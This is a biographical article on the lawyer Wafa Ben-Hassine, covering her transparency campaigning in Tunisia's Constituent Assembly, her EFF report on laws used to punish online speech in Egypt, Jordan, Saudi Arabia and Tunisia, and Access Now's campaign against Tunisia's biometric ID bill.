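# Wafa Ben-Hassine: career from Tunisian digital rights to technology philanthropy

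## Education and early work in Tunisia

Wafa Ben-Hassine is a New York-licensed lawyer who works on human rights and digital technology. She began her career in Tunisia after the 2011 revolution, working in and around the assembly that wrote the country's new constitution. She then went to law school, wrote a 2016 report on laws used to punish online speech, and led policy work in the Middle East and North Africa (MENA) for Access Now. She is now a director at Omidyar Network, where her portfolio includes AI governance.

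Digital rights are human rights, such as privacy and free expression, as they apply to the internet and other digital technology. Access Now is an international non-profit that defends human rights online. Omidyar Network, a US philanthropic organization founded by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam, funds work on technology and society.

Most of the facts about her early career come from profiles on the websites of organizations she has worked with, and she probably supplied the text for many of these profiles. Some of the facts can be checked against newspaper reports, blog posts and election observers' statements. Until a few years ago she spelled her surname Ben Hassine.

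### Education and student presidency

Ben-Hassine earned a BA in political science, with a focus on public law, at the University of California, San Diego, and a Juris Doctor (JD) at the University of Denver. Her advisory-board profile at Library Futures, *Wafa Ben-Hassine*, also lists a minor in Middle Eastern Studies with the BA and a certificate in international law with the JD. Her Omidyar Network staff page, *Wafa Ben-Hassine*, lists her New York law licence. The only sources for the degrees and the licence are profiles, though profiles from different years agree on them.

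Her student presidency is better documented, because the campus newspaper, the UCSD Guardian, reported the count. Seven candidates ran for president of UCSD's Associated Students in 2010 under the single transferable vote. Voters ranked the candidates, and when one was eliminated, each of that candidate's ballots passed to the next name on it. The incumbent, Utsav Gupta, led Ben Hassine by 1,153 first preferences to 1,106 and stayed ahead until the last round, when 465 ballots moved to her and she won by 1,991 to 1,713. None of the vice-presidential candidates on her slate won, and a rival slate held most of the council seats when she took office.

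She was still president when Tunisia's president, Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali, fled the country on 14 January 2011. Later that month, in *The Revolution*, an essay for general readers, she recalled the Tunisia she had known on childhood and summer stays, with Ben Ali's portrait in every shop, a ban on political gatherings, and eight offices to visit in one day for a single signature. She wrote that she now wanted to go back and hoped for "a functioning democracy".

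### The Constituent Assembly

On 23 October 2011 Tunisians elected a Constituent Assembly of 217 members to write a new constitution. It first met on 22 November in the Bardo Palace in Tunis, and also served as the country's legislature during the drafting. Six permanent committees of 22 members each drafted different parts of the text, and the first was responsible for the preamble, the opening statement of principles. The full Assembly would then vote on each article and finally on the whole draft, which needed a two-thirds majority to pass.

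According to several profiles, Ben Hassine moved to Tunisia after finishing at UCSD and worked as a legislative aide to one of the members. According to one version of the World Economic Forum's *Wafa Ben-Hassine*, she was Tunisia's "first-ever legislative aide" in 2011 and helped the member draft provisions of the preamble.

The year 2011 is too early for work on the preamble. The Assembly existed for less than six weeks of that year, and its members began work on the constitution on 14 February 2012, according to the Carter Center (2012), a US organization that observed the election and followed the drafting. ConstitutionNet's *Tunisia*, part of an online library on constitution-making, lists drafts of the preamble from 24 April, 15 May and 26 May 2012. She may have joined the member's staff late in 2011 and turned to the preamble the following spring, or the profile may have the wrong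 year.

Her part in drafting the text is harder to check. The Middle East Institute (MEI), a Washington think tank, also credits her with helping to draft the preamble, but it does so in a similar contributor profile, which adds little evidence. None of the profiles names the Assembly member, so she can't be matched to a seat on the preamble committee or to a line of the draft. Whatever she worked on then went through four full drafts of the constitution before the Assembly adopted it in January 2014, by 200 votes to 12.

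Ben-Hassine's job as an aide in the Constituent Assembly is credible, but only her profiles support the claim that she was "Tunisia's first-ever" aide. Members had little help. Mabrouka Mbarek, a member for the Congress for the Republic party, told a press conference in August 2012 that they worked with no office, assistant or telephone, according to *Conférence de presse, 30 août 2012* (2012), an account by Al Bawsala, a Tunisian group that monitored the Assembly. An aide would therefore have been unusual, and quite possibly the first. But nobody seems to have kept a list of aides, and "Tunisia's first-ever" would also have to cover the parliament that sat under Ben Ali. The World Economic Forum's later profile, *Wafa Ben-Hassine*, makes the narrower claim that she was the first aide in the Constituent Assembly. Its profile from her law school years, *Wafa Ben Hassine*, describes her as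 a "legislative assistant" and doesn't mention being first.

### Nawaat and Tunisia Live

She also covered the Assembly for Nawaat, a collective blog that Tunisian activists founded in 2004 to give dissidents a platform. During the uprising, Nawaat advised internet users on how to avoid identification and get around censorship. She told Jadaliyya, an online magazine on the Middle East, that a friend who was a human rights advocate introduced her to the team. She wrote part-time at first and later more or less full-time, spending the day at the Assembly and then writing an article about the vote or what she felt was "in the air".

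At some point in the same period, she was editor-in-chief of Tunisia Live, which the First Amendment Coalition describes as an independent English-language news network in *Omidyar Network's Wafa Ben-Hassine Joins FAC Board of Directors* (2025). The information about this role, too, comes from profiles and announcements.

Her interview with Jadaliyya is mostly about Twitter, and she was warier of it than many people writing about the Arab uprisings. She valued the small communities that formed around narrow subjects, and she thought Tunisians had become far more candid online since Ben Ali's fall, after which they no longer risked jail for a controversial opinion. But she also saw libel and rumour spreading quickly, and groupthink narrowing the range of opinion. Twitter's users were better off than most Tunisians, so a writer could not treat them as representative of the country. She regarded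 a post as a starting point, to be verified unless she knew and trusted the person sharing it. She also thought social media did very little for unemployed young people.

### The OpenGovTN campaign

She also campaigned for open government in Tunis. OpenGovTN, a group of activists supported by some Assembly members, wanted public bodies to publish their documents and data. Its slogan was "7ell", which means "open up"; the 7 stands for an Arabic letter in the spelling Tunisians use online. The first 7ell campaign took place in January 2012, while the Assembly was settling its rules of procedure. Some members displayed the slogan in the chamber, and the Assembly voted to make meetings public by default. Nawaat's *The 7ell campaign a step ahead for the open governance in Tunisia* (2012) called the result a first great victory.

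Profiles call Ben Hassine a founding member or co-founder of the group. Contemporary evidence shows that she was a member by March 2012 but does not establish who founded it. After months of mostly online contact, some members met at Nawaat's offices on 10 March, and Nawaat (2012) published her report of the evening. According to the report, the members arrived without an agenda and had to write one first. They complained that nobody could follow who was doing what in the Facebook group, and that anyone without a Facebook account was in effect shut out. They offered plenty of ideas but made almost no commitments. She wrote that most people had come to give their opinions, and that the group needed members who would put in time.

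Ben-Hassine translated a French list of promises for Nawaat. Mohamed Abbou, the minister of administrative reform, had made them on the radio in answer to questions, some of them from the group. He promised to apply the 2011 decree on access to administrative documents and to publish the detailed budgets of government agencies and ministers' declarations of their assets. Around the same time, she criticized his ministry for failing to coordinate with civil society. SAHA, an archive in South Africa, repeated the criticism in a news item, *Tunisia* (2012).

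By April, the Assembly's website was almost empty, although its rules promised openness. Nawaat's *Mission Impossible* (2012), posted on 26 April, estimated that the six constitutional committees had produced at least 216 sets of minutes, none of them public. The estimate assumed that each committee had met three times a week for at least three months and produced minutes at every meeting. The writer had been at the Assembly nearly every day for about a month and had obtained some papers as favours from individual members. Most of the members asked did not have the minutes of their own committees and thought they were already online.

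The writer was very probably Ben Hassine. A second post on Nawaat, dated 25 May, repeats the passage on the committees almost word for word, and a reader's reply to it begins "Wafa". The routine also matches the one she described to Jadaliyya.

216 is somewhat too high as a minimum. If the committees started on the date the Carter Center gives for the start of drafting, they had worked for a little over ten weeks by 26 April. At three meetings a week, each committee would have produced about 31 sets of minutes, for a total of about 185. The difference hardly affects the complaint, since the Assembly's page for committee activities was blank.

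The May post went through the rules clause by clause. Committees had to announce their agendas on the website, and the same calculation, extended to four months, showed 288 missing. They also had to post their reports, but only three committees had done so, none of which was working on the constitution. The rules opened plenary sessions to citizens, but the doorman at the palace asked visitors whether they were press and usually turned away those who were not. Two weeks earlier, the Carter Center had described the same pattern, with journalists admitted freely and civil society groups mostly kept out of committee meetings. However, it read the rules as requiring committees to publish reports but not verbatim records of their meetings, which was slightly less favourable to the campaigners.

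OpenGovTN's second campaign, 7ell2, pressed two demands. The Assembly should make every vote traceable, so that citizens could see how each member had voted, and it should publish all committee minutes and summary reports on its website. On 14 May the group met the Assembly's president, Mustapha Ben Jaafar, who promised that both would be under way by their next meeting. That meeting took place on 4 June with Karima Souid, the member responsible for information and communication. Nawaat reported what she offered:

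- From 11 June the Assembly would publish committee minutes and reports.
- It would publish attendance lists for plenary sessions, separating excused from unexcused absences.
- An electronic system would make votes traceable, once the Assembly had secured a grant from the United Nations Development Programme.
- Older minutes and attendance lists would follow "eventually".

Most of the activists counted this as progress but objected to the format, because the attendance lists would go online as scanned PDFs. A reader could look up who missed a given session, but counting a member's absences since November 2011 would mean opening every file and copying out the names by hand. The Nawaat article called for one downloadable spreadsheet covering every session, and for a permanent office in the Assembly to organize and publish its information. Attendance mattered because the rules allowed only three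 absences, with penalties up to expulsion. Observers who counted heads at 22 plenary sessions in early 2013 found an average of 90 of the 217 members present.

The promises were not kept. The campaigners made formal requests on 12 July and 1 August, and when the Assembly did not reply, they treated its silence as a refusal, which the access decree allowed after 15 days. On 29 August Al Bawsala, Nawaat and four citizens from OpenGovTN, not including Ben Hassine, filed a complaint with the administrative court. Amira Yahyaoui, who led Al Bawsala, rejected the technical excuse about votes because she had visited the room where the Assembly processed them and seen a slip come out each time with the member's name and vote. By then Al Bawsala had posted 120 sets of minutes on its own website, none of which the Assembly had published on the official one. In late September the Carter Center found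 that vote results, attendance lists and committee minutes were still missing.

The World Economic Forum profile with the 2011 date also describes Ben Hassine as "one of the lead assemblers" of Tunisia's later membership of the Open Government Partnership, an international body in which governments and civil society agree on commitments to openness. The Partnership published an article in 2012 explaining OpenGovTN's slogan to foreign readers, but the article does not mention her, so the claim about her role in Tunisia's accession rests on the profile.

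### Law school years

While studying at Denver, she was founder and executive director of LEAD (Legal Education Advancement and Development) Tunisia. The only evidence for it is the law-school profile from the World Economic Forum, which gives its name and her title but does not describe its activities.

She also held two internships, according to Jadaliyya's *Wafa Ben Hassine* and the MEI profile. One was in The Hague, in the Appeals Chamber of the Special Tribunal for Lebanon. The United Nations and Lebanon set up that court to try the people accused of the 2005 bombing that killed former prime minister Rafik Hariri. The other was at the US State Department's Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor, where she helped draft the department's yearly reports on human rights in other countries.

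## Research on laws used to punish online speech

In spring 2016 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organization in San Francisco, published Ben Hassine's *The Crime of Speech*, a report on the laws Arab governments used to arrest people for what they wrote online. After covering lawmaking in Tunis, she now examined how police and prosecutors used the law. According to EFF, the report came out of her six months' work as an Information Controls Fellow. The fellowship is a program of the Open Technology Fund, a US government-funded body that supports internet freedom, and pays for research into how governments restrict the flow of information.

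Human rights groups often complained that governments abused security laws to silence critics. Ben Hassine pointed out that researchers did not track which laws the authorities used and had no solid data on arrests or time served. Terminology was also a problem. In the United States, "cybercrime" covers crimes such as breaking into networks, identity theft and software piracy, while in some Arab countries cybercrime laws mainly prohibit certain kinds of speech.

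### Method

She started with every country in the Arab world and selected Egypt, Jordan, Saudi Arabia and Tunisia. She checked whether each country had a counterterrorism law that she could obtain and, if not, whether its government or parliament had debated a draft. She did the same for cybercrime laws. She also considered how often the international media reported on human rights violations in each country.

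Because of the third question, she leaned towards countries where arrests make the news, which suits a database built from news reports. Saudi Arabia was an odd choice because, as Ben Hassine wrote, few national or international outlets took note of arrests there. She probably missed more arrests there than in the other countries.

She took most of the legal texts from the Arab Digital Rights Dataset, compiled by the Lebanese group Social Media Exchange, and looked for gaps that invited abuse. She then used news stories and alerts and appeals from non-governmental organizations to record by hand each arrest or detention going back to 2011. She also followed the cases through court where she could, to see whether judges dropped charges or tried to balance security against free expression. This part of the research was the least complete because she could not obtain many of the court decisions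 and appeals. EFF released her data as spreadsheets that anyone may reuse.

Ben Hassine defined a counterterrorism law as any national document with legal force that explicitly purports to fight terrorism and maintain the "integrity of the state" or "national security". She defined a cybercrime law as any such document whose stated aim is to fight everyday online dangers, such as fraud, stalking, money laundering and harassment. Either could be a statute, a decree or a court decision. Both definitions depend on a law's declared purpose, so a defamation article in a penal code counts as neither, even if police use it against a Facebook post.

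### What the cases showed

She first hypothesized that Arab governments relied mainly on cybercrime and counterterrorism laws to suppress assembly and expression online. After indexing the cases, she kept this hypothesis for Jordan and Saudi Arabia but dropped it for Egypt and Tunisia.

| Country | What she counted | Number | Main legal tool, in her view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Cases with counterterrorism-related charges since 2012 | 28 | Protest law |
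| Jordan | Counterterrorism-related arrests for online activity | 18 | Counterterrorism law |
| Jordan | Cybercrime cases | 4 | |
| Saudi Arabia | People jailed on counterterrorism grounds for online expression since 2011 | At least 39 | Counterterrorism law |
| Tunisia | Prosecutions under the counterterrorism law, out of 11 for online expression | 2 | Defamation and drug laws |

These figures are all lower bounds, since she could count only publicly known arrests. They also mix charges, arrests and people in jail over different periods, so they can't be used to rank the four countries. Half of the hypothesis could not have held in Egypt or Tunisia, because Egypt had no cybercrime law at the time and Tunisia had only a draft, which leaked in July 2014.

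Ben Hassine concluded that Egyptian authorities used a law banning unlicensed street demonstrations against online critics more often than they charged them with terrorism. She had expected the government to start bringing terrorism charges as soon as it had a new counterterrorism law, which it got in August 2015. Among hundreds of internet-related arrests, she found 28 cases with such charges. Her main example was Hossam Bahgat, a journalist for the news site Mada Masr. The authorities held him for three days in November 2015 over an article about the conviction of 26 military officers for plotting a coup.

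She had less evidence for that conclusion than for the 28, and she gave no count of cases under the protest law. She cited a list of 62 journalists detained or jailed by September 2015, but most faced penal code charges. In the best-known case she discussed, prosecutors charged Alaa Abdel Fattah, a blogger and software developer, under the penal code and the protest law with joining a gathering of more than five people, which is an offence of assembly regardless of what he had written online. Counterterrorism charges seem to have been a small part of the Egyptian total, but it isn't clear which law accounted for the largest part.

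Ben Hassine's report also gives two dates for the protest law, 2014 in the summary and 24 November 2013 in the body. EFF repeated the 2014 date in its announcement, while the Open Technology Fund gives November 2013. The 2013 date is right, since security forces arrested Abdel Fattah on 28 November 2013, four days after the law passed.

The Tunisian result depends on which arrests Ben Hassine excluded. Besides the 11 prosecutions, she reviewed the Interior Ministry's Facebook page, which had carried more than 8,200 posts since 2011, and found at least 12 instances of arrests over social media activity, involving 62 people between 2014 and 2016. The ministry usually called them terrorists and withheld their names, and she could not tell which law it had used, so she excluded them. If all 62 faced counterterrorism charges, the share of people charged under counterterrorism law would rise from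 2 in 11 to 64 in 73, and Tunisia's result would be much closer to Jordan's. Some of the 62 may also have done more than criticize the government. One post announced the arrest of eight people for inciting attacks on tourist areas and the assassination of political figures.

Ben-Hassine claimed that Tunisia relied on defamation and drug laws, but she gave examples and did not track how many such cases there were. Rached Khiari, who ran the Al Sada news site, received a three-month suspended sentence for publishing a video in which a mother cursed the judge who had jailed her son. A military court sentenced the blogger Yassine Ayari in absentia to three years for Facebook posts that criticized the defence minister, and later rulings cut the term to six months. Nine of the 11 prosecutions she did track must have relied on laws other than the counterterrorism law, which is consistent with her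 claim about defamation. On drugs, she cited the Interior Ministry's figure of 516 arrests for cannabis use in November 2015. She added, without giving a source, that many of those arrested were activists or prominent voices on privacy.

The Jordanian cases fit the hypothesis best, though mostly through counterterrorism law, and 8 of the 18 arrests took place in 2015. The Saudi category is looser. It goes back to 2011, but the counterterrorism law she described dates from January 2014. She also discussed the human rights lawyer Waleed Abu Al-Khair under counterterrorism, although by her own account prosecutors charged him under the 2007 cybercrime law. His case is connected to terrorism because the Specialized Criminal Court, which Saudi Arabia set up for terrorism trials, sentenced him to 15 years.

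Ben Hassine also reported that she had found no example of police arresting actual hackers. However, she had built her database from reports of people arrested for online expression and from appeals by human rights groups, which rarely take up fraud cases. Ordinary cybercrime cases could have been common without appearing in it. EFF repeated her finding in its announcement, and The New Arab's *Silencing online dissent in the Arab world* (2016) called it surprising.

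### Rule by law

In all four countries, Ben-Hassine saw the authorities work in two steps. First they classify the act. A Facebook post criticizing the government might count as journalism, in which case its writer will probably face the press code. It might instead count as ordinary speech, which often has less protection and can fall under cybercrime and counterterrorism laws. Then a police officer picks one or two laws to match, and the prosecutor, sometimes with the police, works out the strategy most likely to secure a conviction. Ben-Hassine called this "rule by law", meaning that the authorities have already decided to punish someone and use the law to do it, whereas under the rule of law, the law binds the authorities too.

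In April 2015, several news websites carried an article by Jamal Ayoub, a Jordanian opinion writer, criticizing the Saudi-led bombing campaign in Yemen, which Jordan had joined. The authorities classified the article as an act that disturbed Jordan's relations with a foreign state rather than as journalism.

That was already an offence under the penal code, but amendments passed in June 2014 had also made it terrorism and dropped the requirement that a terrorist act involve violence. Police arrested Ayoub on 23 April. The State Security Court, whose judges include military officers, ordered 15 days' detention while prosecutors investigated, and he remained in custody until 17 August.

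In January 2014, Jordan limited the State Security Court to terrorism, espionage, treason, counterfeiting and drug offences. Five months later, the amendments made disturbing foreign relations a form of terrorism, which put it within the court's remaining jurisdiction. Ayoub spent almost four months in custody without a verdict, and Ben Hassine did not report how his case ended.

Ben-Hassine's claim that the authorities choose the person first and then the law is harder to show. She inferred it from the outcomes of cases, with few court records available. EFF stated it more firmly, writing that police apply these laws only after identifying the journalist or protester they want to arrest. Police may instead react to a post that offends someone powerful and use whichever law is broadest. Khiari's case shows at least that prosecutors had a choice of laws. He ran a news site, and Tunisia had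 adopted a press code in 2011, but they charged him under article 86 of the Telecommunications Code, which punishes insulting others over public networks.

Ben Hassine concluded that the regional approach to internet freedom was "dead" because each government relied on laws from its own country's history. (She later led policy for the whole region at Access Now.) She also urged non-profits to record arrests in a shared public database, which would have saved her much of the manual work. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Freedom of expression on the Internet at risk from anti-cybercrime laws* (2025) refers to 225 cases from across the region between 2018 and 2020, which the centre had compiled with a law clinic at Berkeley, though nothing indicates that her proposal prompted this work.

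### Cybercrime laws since 2016

Her original hypothesis fits the four countries better today than when she revised it, because all four now have cybercrime laws and have used them against online speech.

Jordan's current Cybercrime Law dates from 2023 and replaced a 2015 law. Of the country's cybercrime laws, Ben Hassine had discussed only the one from 2010. MENA Rights Group's 2026 report, *From online dissent to terrorism*, describes the 2023 law as the main instrument against online expression. In Ben Hassine's data, that instrument had been counterterrorism law. The activist Kamil al-Zoubi has faced charges both before and after the 2023 law. Intelligence agents arrested him in December 2014 over posts about royal spending, and he was charged with "insulting the King" in the State Security Court. In January and February 2026, an ordinary court in Amman sentenced him twice under the Cybercrime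 Law, to two years each time.

Saudi Arabia still uses its 2007 cybercrime law, and in 2017 it replaced its counterterrorism law with one that defines terrorism even more broadly. MENA Rights Group also follows the case of Manahel al-Otaibi, a fitness instructor who posted about women's rights. She first faced a cybercrime charge with a maximum sentence of five years. A judge then sent the case to the Specialized Criminal Court, where prosecutors added a terrorism charge over a tweet. The court sentenced her to 11 years, which it cut to five in August 2025.

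Egypt passed its first cybercrime law in 2018. Access Now objected that it punished "harming family values" and threats to national security without defining either, and that it allowed the authorities to block websites. The authorities also have other means of restricting online speech. On 27 October 2026 a Cairo court ordered the closure of Mada Masr, the site Bahgat had written for (Mandour, 2026, *How Egypt’s laws are used to choke its independent press*). Its editor, Lina Attalah, also faces charges of publishing false news and running a website without a licence. On 28 October the cabinet said it was preparing higher fines for false news (Abbas, 2026, *Egypt Moves to Raise Fines for False News, Reviews Digital Safety Measures*).

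Tunisia's cybercrime law, Decree-Law 54, is a 2022 presidential decree that set a penalty of five years in prison for spreading false news online, and up to ten if the target was a public official. President Kais Saied reduced the penalties on 30 September 2026. Amara (2026) called this a rare retreat in *Tunisian president eases cybercrime penalties after rights groups' criticism*. A first offence now brings a fine of 10,000 to 20,000 dinars and a repeat offence six months in prison, with penalties still doubled when the target is a public official, according to Xinhua's *Tunisia amends cybercrime law to replace prison terms with fines* (2026). The International Commission of Jurists, an organization of judges and lawyers, concluded in November that the amending decree was still contrary to Tunisia's human rights obligations.

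Prosecutors also still use the older provisions. HuMENA's *Criminalization of Journalistic Expression in Tunisia* (2026) criticizes them for using Decree-Law 54 and article 86, which they had used against Khiari, instead of the press code.

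## Access Now: the biometric ID campaign and work at the United Nations

By November 2016 Ben-Hassine had joined Access Now in Tunis and was campaigning against a government bill on identity cards. Her EFF report had examined laws already in force, but this bill was still in parliament, so she could try to change it.

### Her posts

Ben-Hassine started at Access Now as a policy analyst for the Middle East and North Africa (MENA). *Meeting Wafa Ben Hassine, MENA Policy Analyst* (Privacy and Personality, 2016) describes her as leading the organization's policy and advocacy in the region. She still used the analyst title in July 2017, in *Take action*, an appeal to Access Now's supporters (Ben-Hassine, 2017). By January 2018 she was policy counsel for MENA, a lawyer who analyses laws and argues for changes to them but does not represent clients in court.

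The new title may not have changed her work much. Access Now's *Wafa Ben-Hassine (Archived Bio)* describes her policy counsel job in almost the same words the 2016 page used for the analyst job. According to a later job advert, Access Now's *Policy Counsel*, the organization sometimes fills the counsel post with an analyst. The archived bio also lists a second title, global policy counsel, under which she argued for digital rights at the United Nations and other international bodies.

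Her last known post there was MENA policy manager. In that job she ran the regional policy and advocacy team and guided the organization's strategy in the region, according to Digital Arabia Network's *Wafaa Ben-Hassine*. The post was probably a promotion, since the policy counsel reports to a regional manager in the job advert.

She left Access Now some time after December 2018, but the exact date is uncertain. The United Nations listed her as Access Now's policy counsel when it published an article of hers that month. Inkyfada's *Biometric ID* (2018), a Tunisian news outlet's account of the bill, called her a former adviser to Access Now in March 2018, which is too early. An undated World Economic Forum profile describes her as a consultant whose most recent post was the manager's job.

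### The bill of August 2016

The Interior Ministry's bill reached parliament on 5 August 2016. It proposed a biometric ID, meaning an identity card whose chip stores body data such as fingerprints, and would have amended a 1993 law from Ben Ali's time. Global Voices' *Experts Cast Doubt on Tunisia’s Biometric Identification Bill* sets out the main changes:

- The chip would hold the owner's photograph, digitized fingerprint, social security number and home address.
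- Citizens would have to carry the card from the age of 15 instead of 18.
- Anyone who refused to show it to the police could go to prison for 15 days.
- The card would no longer state the holder's occupation or, for married and widowed women, the husband's name.

Tunisian identity cards already had a printed thumbprint, which the chip would make machine-readable. Chawki Gaddes, the head of the national data protection authority, thought such a card could be safe with proper safeguards. His main worry, which he repeated in Nawaat's *Tunisia’s Interior Ministry makes haste to impose a biometric ID system* (2022), was a database of everyone's biometric data under the Interior Ministry's control. A chip alone lets an officer check that a finger matches the card in front of him, while a national database would also let the police take a print from anywhere and search for its owner.

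The government argued that the new card would simplify paperwork, reduce forgery and identity theft, and help fight terrorism. Global Voices reported that in a May 2016 poll by the data protection authority, 77.5% of respondents approved of biometric IDs, and 88.7% would have let the government collect more information about them to fight terrorism.

Ben-Hassine told Inkyfada that people who knew about the bill did not want to hand over the text, and that she felt she had to "beg" for it. In a December 2016 op-ed for The New Arab, she objected that the bill did not specify which data would go into the encrypted part of the card, where the state would store the data or for how long. It also did not say which officials could see the data, under what legal standard, or whether foreign governments could too. The ministry had not consulted the data protection authority, although a 2004 law entitled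 the authority to give an opinion on such bills. She argued that a central store of data would attract hackers and tempt officials, in a country where Ben Ali's police had spied on citizens online and in the street. She also argued that it would violate article 24 of the 2014 constitution, which obliges the state to protect personal information.

She also doubted that Tunisia needed the card, since the ministry had never made use of the bar code on the old one.

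Some of her claims went further than the evidence. In the op-ed, she listed whether there would be a database among the bill's unanswered questions, then objected that the bill creates one. In her July 2017 appeal, she wrote that a private company would own and operate the database, but according to Inkyfada, nobody had yet identified the company that would make the cards. Her colleague Emna Sayadi was more careful, saying that most states hire an outside company, often a foreign one, and that this company would have access to the data.

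Ben-Hassine's claim in the op-ed that citizens could get five years in prison for trying to decrypt data on their own cards is also disputed. According to Global Voices, the bill did not explicitly deal with decryption, and the five years came from a penal code article on forging identity documents. In July 2017, seven months after first describing the sentence, she attributed it to recent amendments. A prosecutor might have interpreted the forgery article broadly enough to cover decryption, and her earlier research gave her reason to expect that.

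### The vote of July 2017

On 18 November 2016, six associations brought together by Access Now called on parliament to reject the bill. The parliamentary committee on rights and freedoms then set the bill aside for months before taking it up again in May 2017, "probably under pressure from the Ministry of the Interior", as Ben-Hassine told Inkyfada. The committee heard Gaddes on 19 May and the ministry a week later. According to Sayadi, members spent their time on financing and what to do about lost cards. They approved the bill on 7 July with minor changes, a decision Ben-Hassine called "catastrophic".

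Parliament planned to debate the biometric ID proposal on 19 July. On 11 July, Ben-Hassine asked Access Now's supporters to share a Facebook note in which the campaigners had tagged members of parliament, so that the members would receive many notifications before the vote. Her partners included Nawaat and OpenGovTN, which she knew from her earlier years in Tunis. She now put the cost of the cards at 30 million dinars or more (about $13 million), whereas in the December op-ed she had written of wasting "hundreds of thousands of dinars".

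The vote did not take place because parliament ran out of time while working on other bills, including one on violence against women. Access Now's supporters had little to do with this. In August, parliament sent the ID bill back to the committee.

During the delay, on 25 August, Access Now published an English translation of the bill, so foreign journalists and organizations could read a text that Ben-Hassine had struggled to get in Arabic. A post five days later called the project Tunisia's "Aadhaar", after India's biometric ID system. According to Inkyfada, a journalist soon afterwards paid an agent less than 10 euros and within minutes had access to a server with Aadhaar data on 1.2 billion people.

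Access Now and Al Bawsala, the group that had monitored the Constituent Assembly, also worked out amendments to the bill with Gaddes's support. Ben-Hassine had asked parliament in July to reject the bill, but by January the campaigners were also trying to make it safe in case it passed.

### The amendments and the withdrawal

The committee's membership changed in October 2017, and parliament put the bill back on its agenda for 9 January 2018. Committee members from several parties kept Ben-Hassine and Sayadi informed about meetings and the progress of discussions. Gaddes testified again on 4 January, and the campaigners sent their recommendations that day to the committee's chair and at least one representative of each party.

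The committee heard from the ministry on 5 January. One ministry representative showed members how easily a card reader worked, which reminded Sayadi of a sales pitch. Access Now's *Biometric ID vs. privacy* adds that the interior minister, Lotfi Brahem, assured the committee that nobody could hack the data. When members doubted this, the ministry's side asked whether they didn't trust the Interior Ministry. The chair replied by asking whether Tunisia was run by trust or by law.

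On 8 January the bill went to the Consensus Commission, a group of influential members who met behind closed doors to settle disputes before a vote. Its agreements had no legal force, but the full parliament usually followed them. One member from the Nidaa Tounes party wanted every Tunisian's fingerprints in a national database. The others did not go along, and the commission adopted three amendments:

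- A reader would have to touch the chip, so that nobody could read a card from a distance without the holder's consent.
- Citizens could see the data on their cards and have errors corrected.
- The state could not keep the photograph and fingerprint after issuing the card.

The third amendment left no data to store in a biometric database. Ben-Hassine, who had campaigned to open the Constituent Assembly's meetings to the public, admitted to Inkyfada that the closed-door commission had "played in our favor", "even if illegal".

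The same day, rumours spread that the ministry was unhappy with the changes and might drop the bill. On 9 January, shortly before the debate, parliament's vice-president announced that the ministry had withdrawn it.

Access Now called this a major victory and credited the hours it had spent talking to members that week. Inkyfada's reconstruction supports the sequence of events and also presents the amendments as a response to civil society. It is only partly independent, though, because its account of the lobbying comes mostly from Ben-Hassine, Sayadi and Mohamed Ben Hamida of Al Bawsala. Neither account quotes the ministry on why it withdrew.

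The campaign deserves most credit for the amendments, which closely match what it had asked for. Gaddes warned the committee about data protection in May 2017 with little result, but members acted when he warned them again in January 2018. By then the committee had new members and the campaigners had approached every party, so it is hard to say which made the difference. Gaddes also had the standing of a public official, and Access Now thanked him for his part.

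Luck also helped, since without the crowded agenda of July 2017, parliament would probably have voted on the version Ben-Hassine considered catastrophic. The ministry made the final decision to withdraw the bill, most likely because it did not want a card without a database. Ben-Hassine told Inkyfada that the campaigners "would almost have preferred the law to pass", because the amended text protected people's data. The withdrawal left the ministry free to try again with a text of its own.

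### The 2024 laws

Ben-Hassine feared that the ministry would bring the card back by government decree, bypassing parliament, but it eventually went through parliament. The ministry revived the project in 2022, and the data protection authority, Al Bawsala and Access Now again asked it to give up the database. The ministry's fourth draft reached parliament's rights committee in December 2023, according to Access Now's *Eight years in the making*. The committee approved it on 28 February 2024 without consulting the public, and parliament adopted it by an overwhelming majority on 6 March, together with a law on biometric passports.

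The day before the vote, several members proposed an amendment to bar the Interior Ministry from creating a central biometric database. Parliament rejected the amendment, and with it the main safeguard that the Consensus Commission had accepted six years earlier. Ben-Hassine had left Access Now by then. Marwa Fatafta, its policy and advocacy director for the region, called the vote "a sad end to eight years of civil society campaigning".

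Rejecting a ban leaves the ministry room to build a database, though it does not create one. The data protection law still dates from 2004 and offers little defence. Global Voices explained during the first campaign that the law lets public bodies process personal data without the data protection authority's permission or the citizen's consent, and that citizens cannot see what public bodies hold on them. According to Biometric Update's trade press report *Tunisia biometric ID card and passport law approved by parliament*, the authority would implement the project, but the public announcements since then have come from ministries.

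The ministries have repeatedly missed their target dates. In March 2024 the committee's chair, Hela Jaballah, expected the rollout to take a year at most, starting with a single pilot centre. She told Managers that the identity card would cost 25 to 40 dinars and the passport 120 to 180 (*Combien les Tunisiens vont-ils payer pour le passeport et la CIN biométriques*, 2024). Officials then aimed for the first half of 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Steps towards digital ID card issuance taken in Gabon and Tunisia*. In December 2025 the communication technologies minister, Sofiene Hemissi, had still not published the call for tenders. Webdo's *The CIN and the biometric passport planned for the end of 2026* (2025) reported that he promised it "very soon", with a start at the end of 2026 or the beginning of 2027.

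As of November 2026, Tunisia does not appear to have started issuing the cards. That month an Interior Ministry official said both the card and the passport were at an "advanced stage", according to allAfrica's *Passeport, carte d'identité et bulletin n° 3* (2026). The foreign minister also told members of parliament that the government was speeding up the issuing of passports, as La Presse de Tunisie's *Tunisiens à l’étranger* (2026) reported. Twelve days later one member, Taïeb Talbi, complained in the chamber that the passport was late and asked why. He worried that the delay was making travel harder for Tunisian students and workers abroad, according to La Presse de Tunisie's *Passeport biométrique* (2026), but did not raise privacy.

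### Other work in the region

Ben-Hassine's staff page also lists posts and statements on other countries, several of which continued her research for EFF. In January 2017 she wrote about Jordan's arrests of people who had criticized the government on social media, and accused the government of using terrorism as an excuse. In September she covered Jordan's blocking of an LGBTQI magazine.

In May 2017 Egypt blocked 21 news websites. More than 20 civil society organizations condemned the blocking in a joint statement, which Access Now published on 30 May. Three weeks later Ben-Hassine followed it with a post on technical evidence of the censorship, gathered by the Open Observatory of Network Interference, a project that measures which sites governments block. Blocking differs from the methods she had studied for EFF because a government can keep readers from reaching an article without bringing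 charges against its writer.

Ben-Hassine also reported that Tunisia had ratified Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, that same month. She called this "profoundly reassuring" in a country where, she wrote, both companies and public bodies showed "rampant disregard" for personal data. Two days after her post, the committee held its first hearing with Gaddes on the ID bill.

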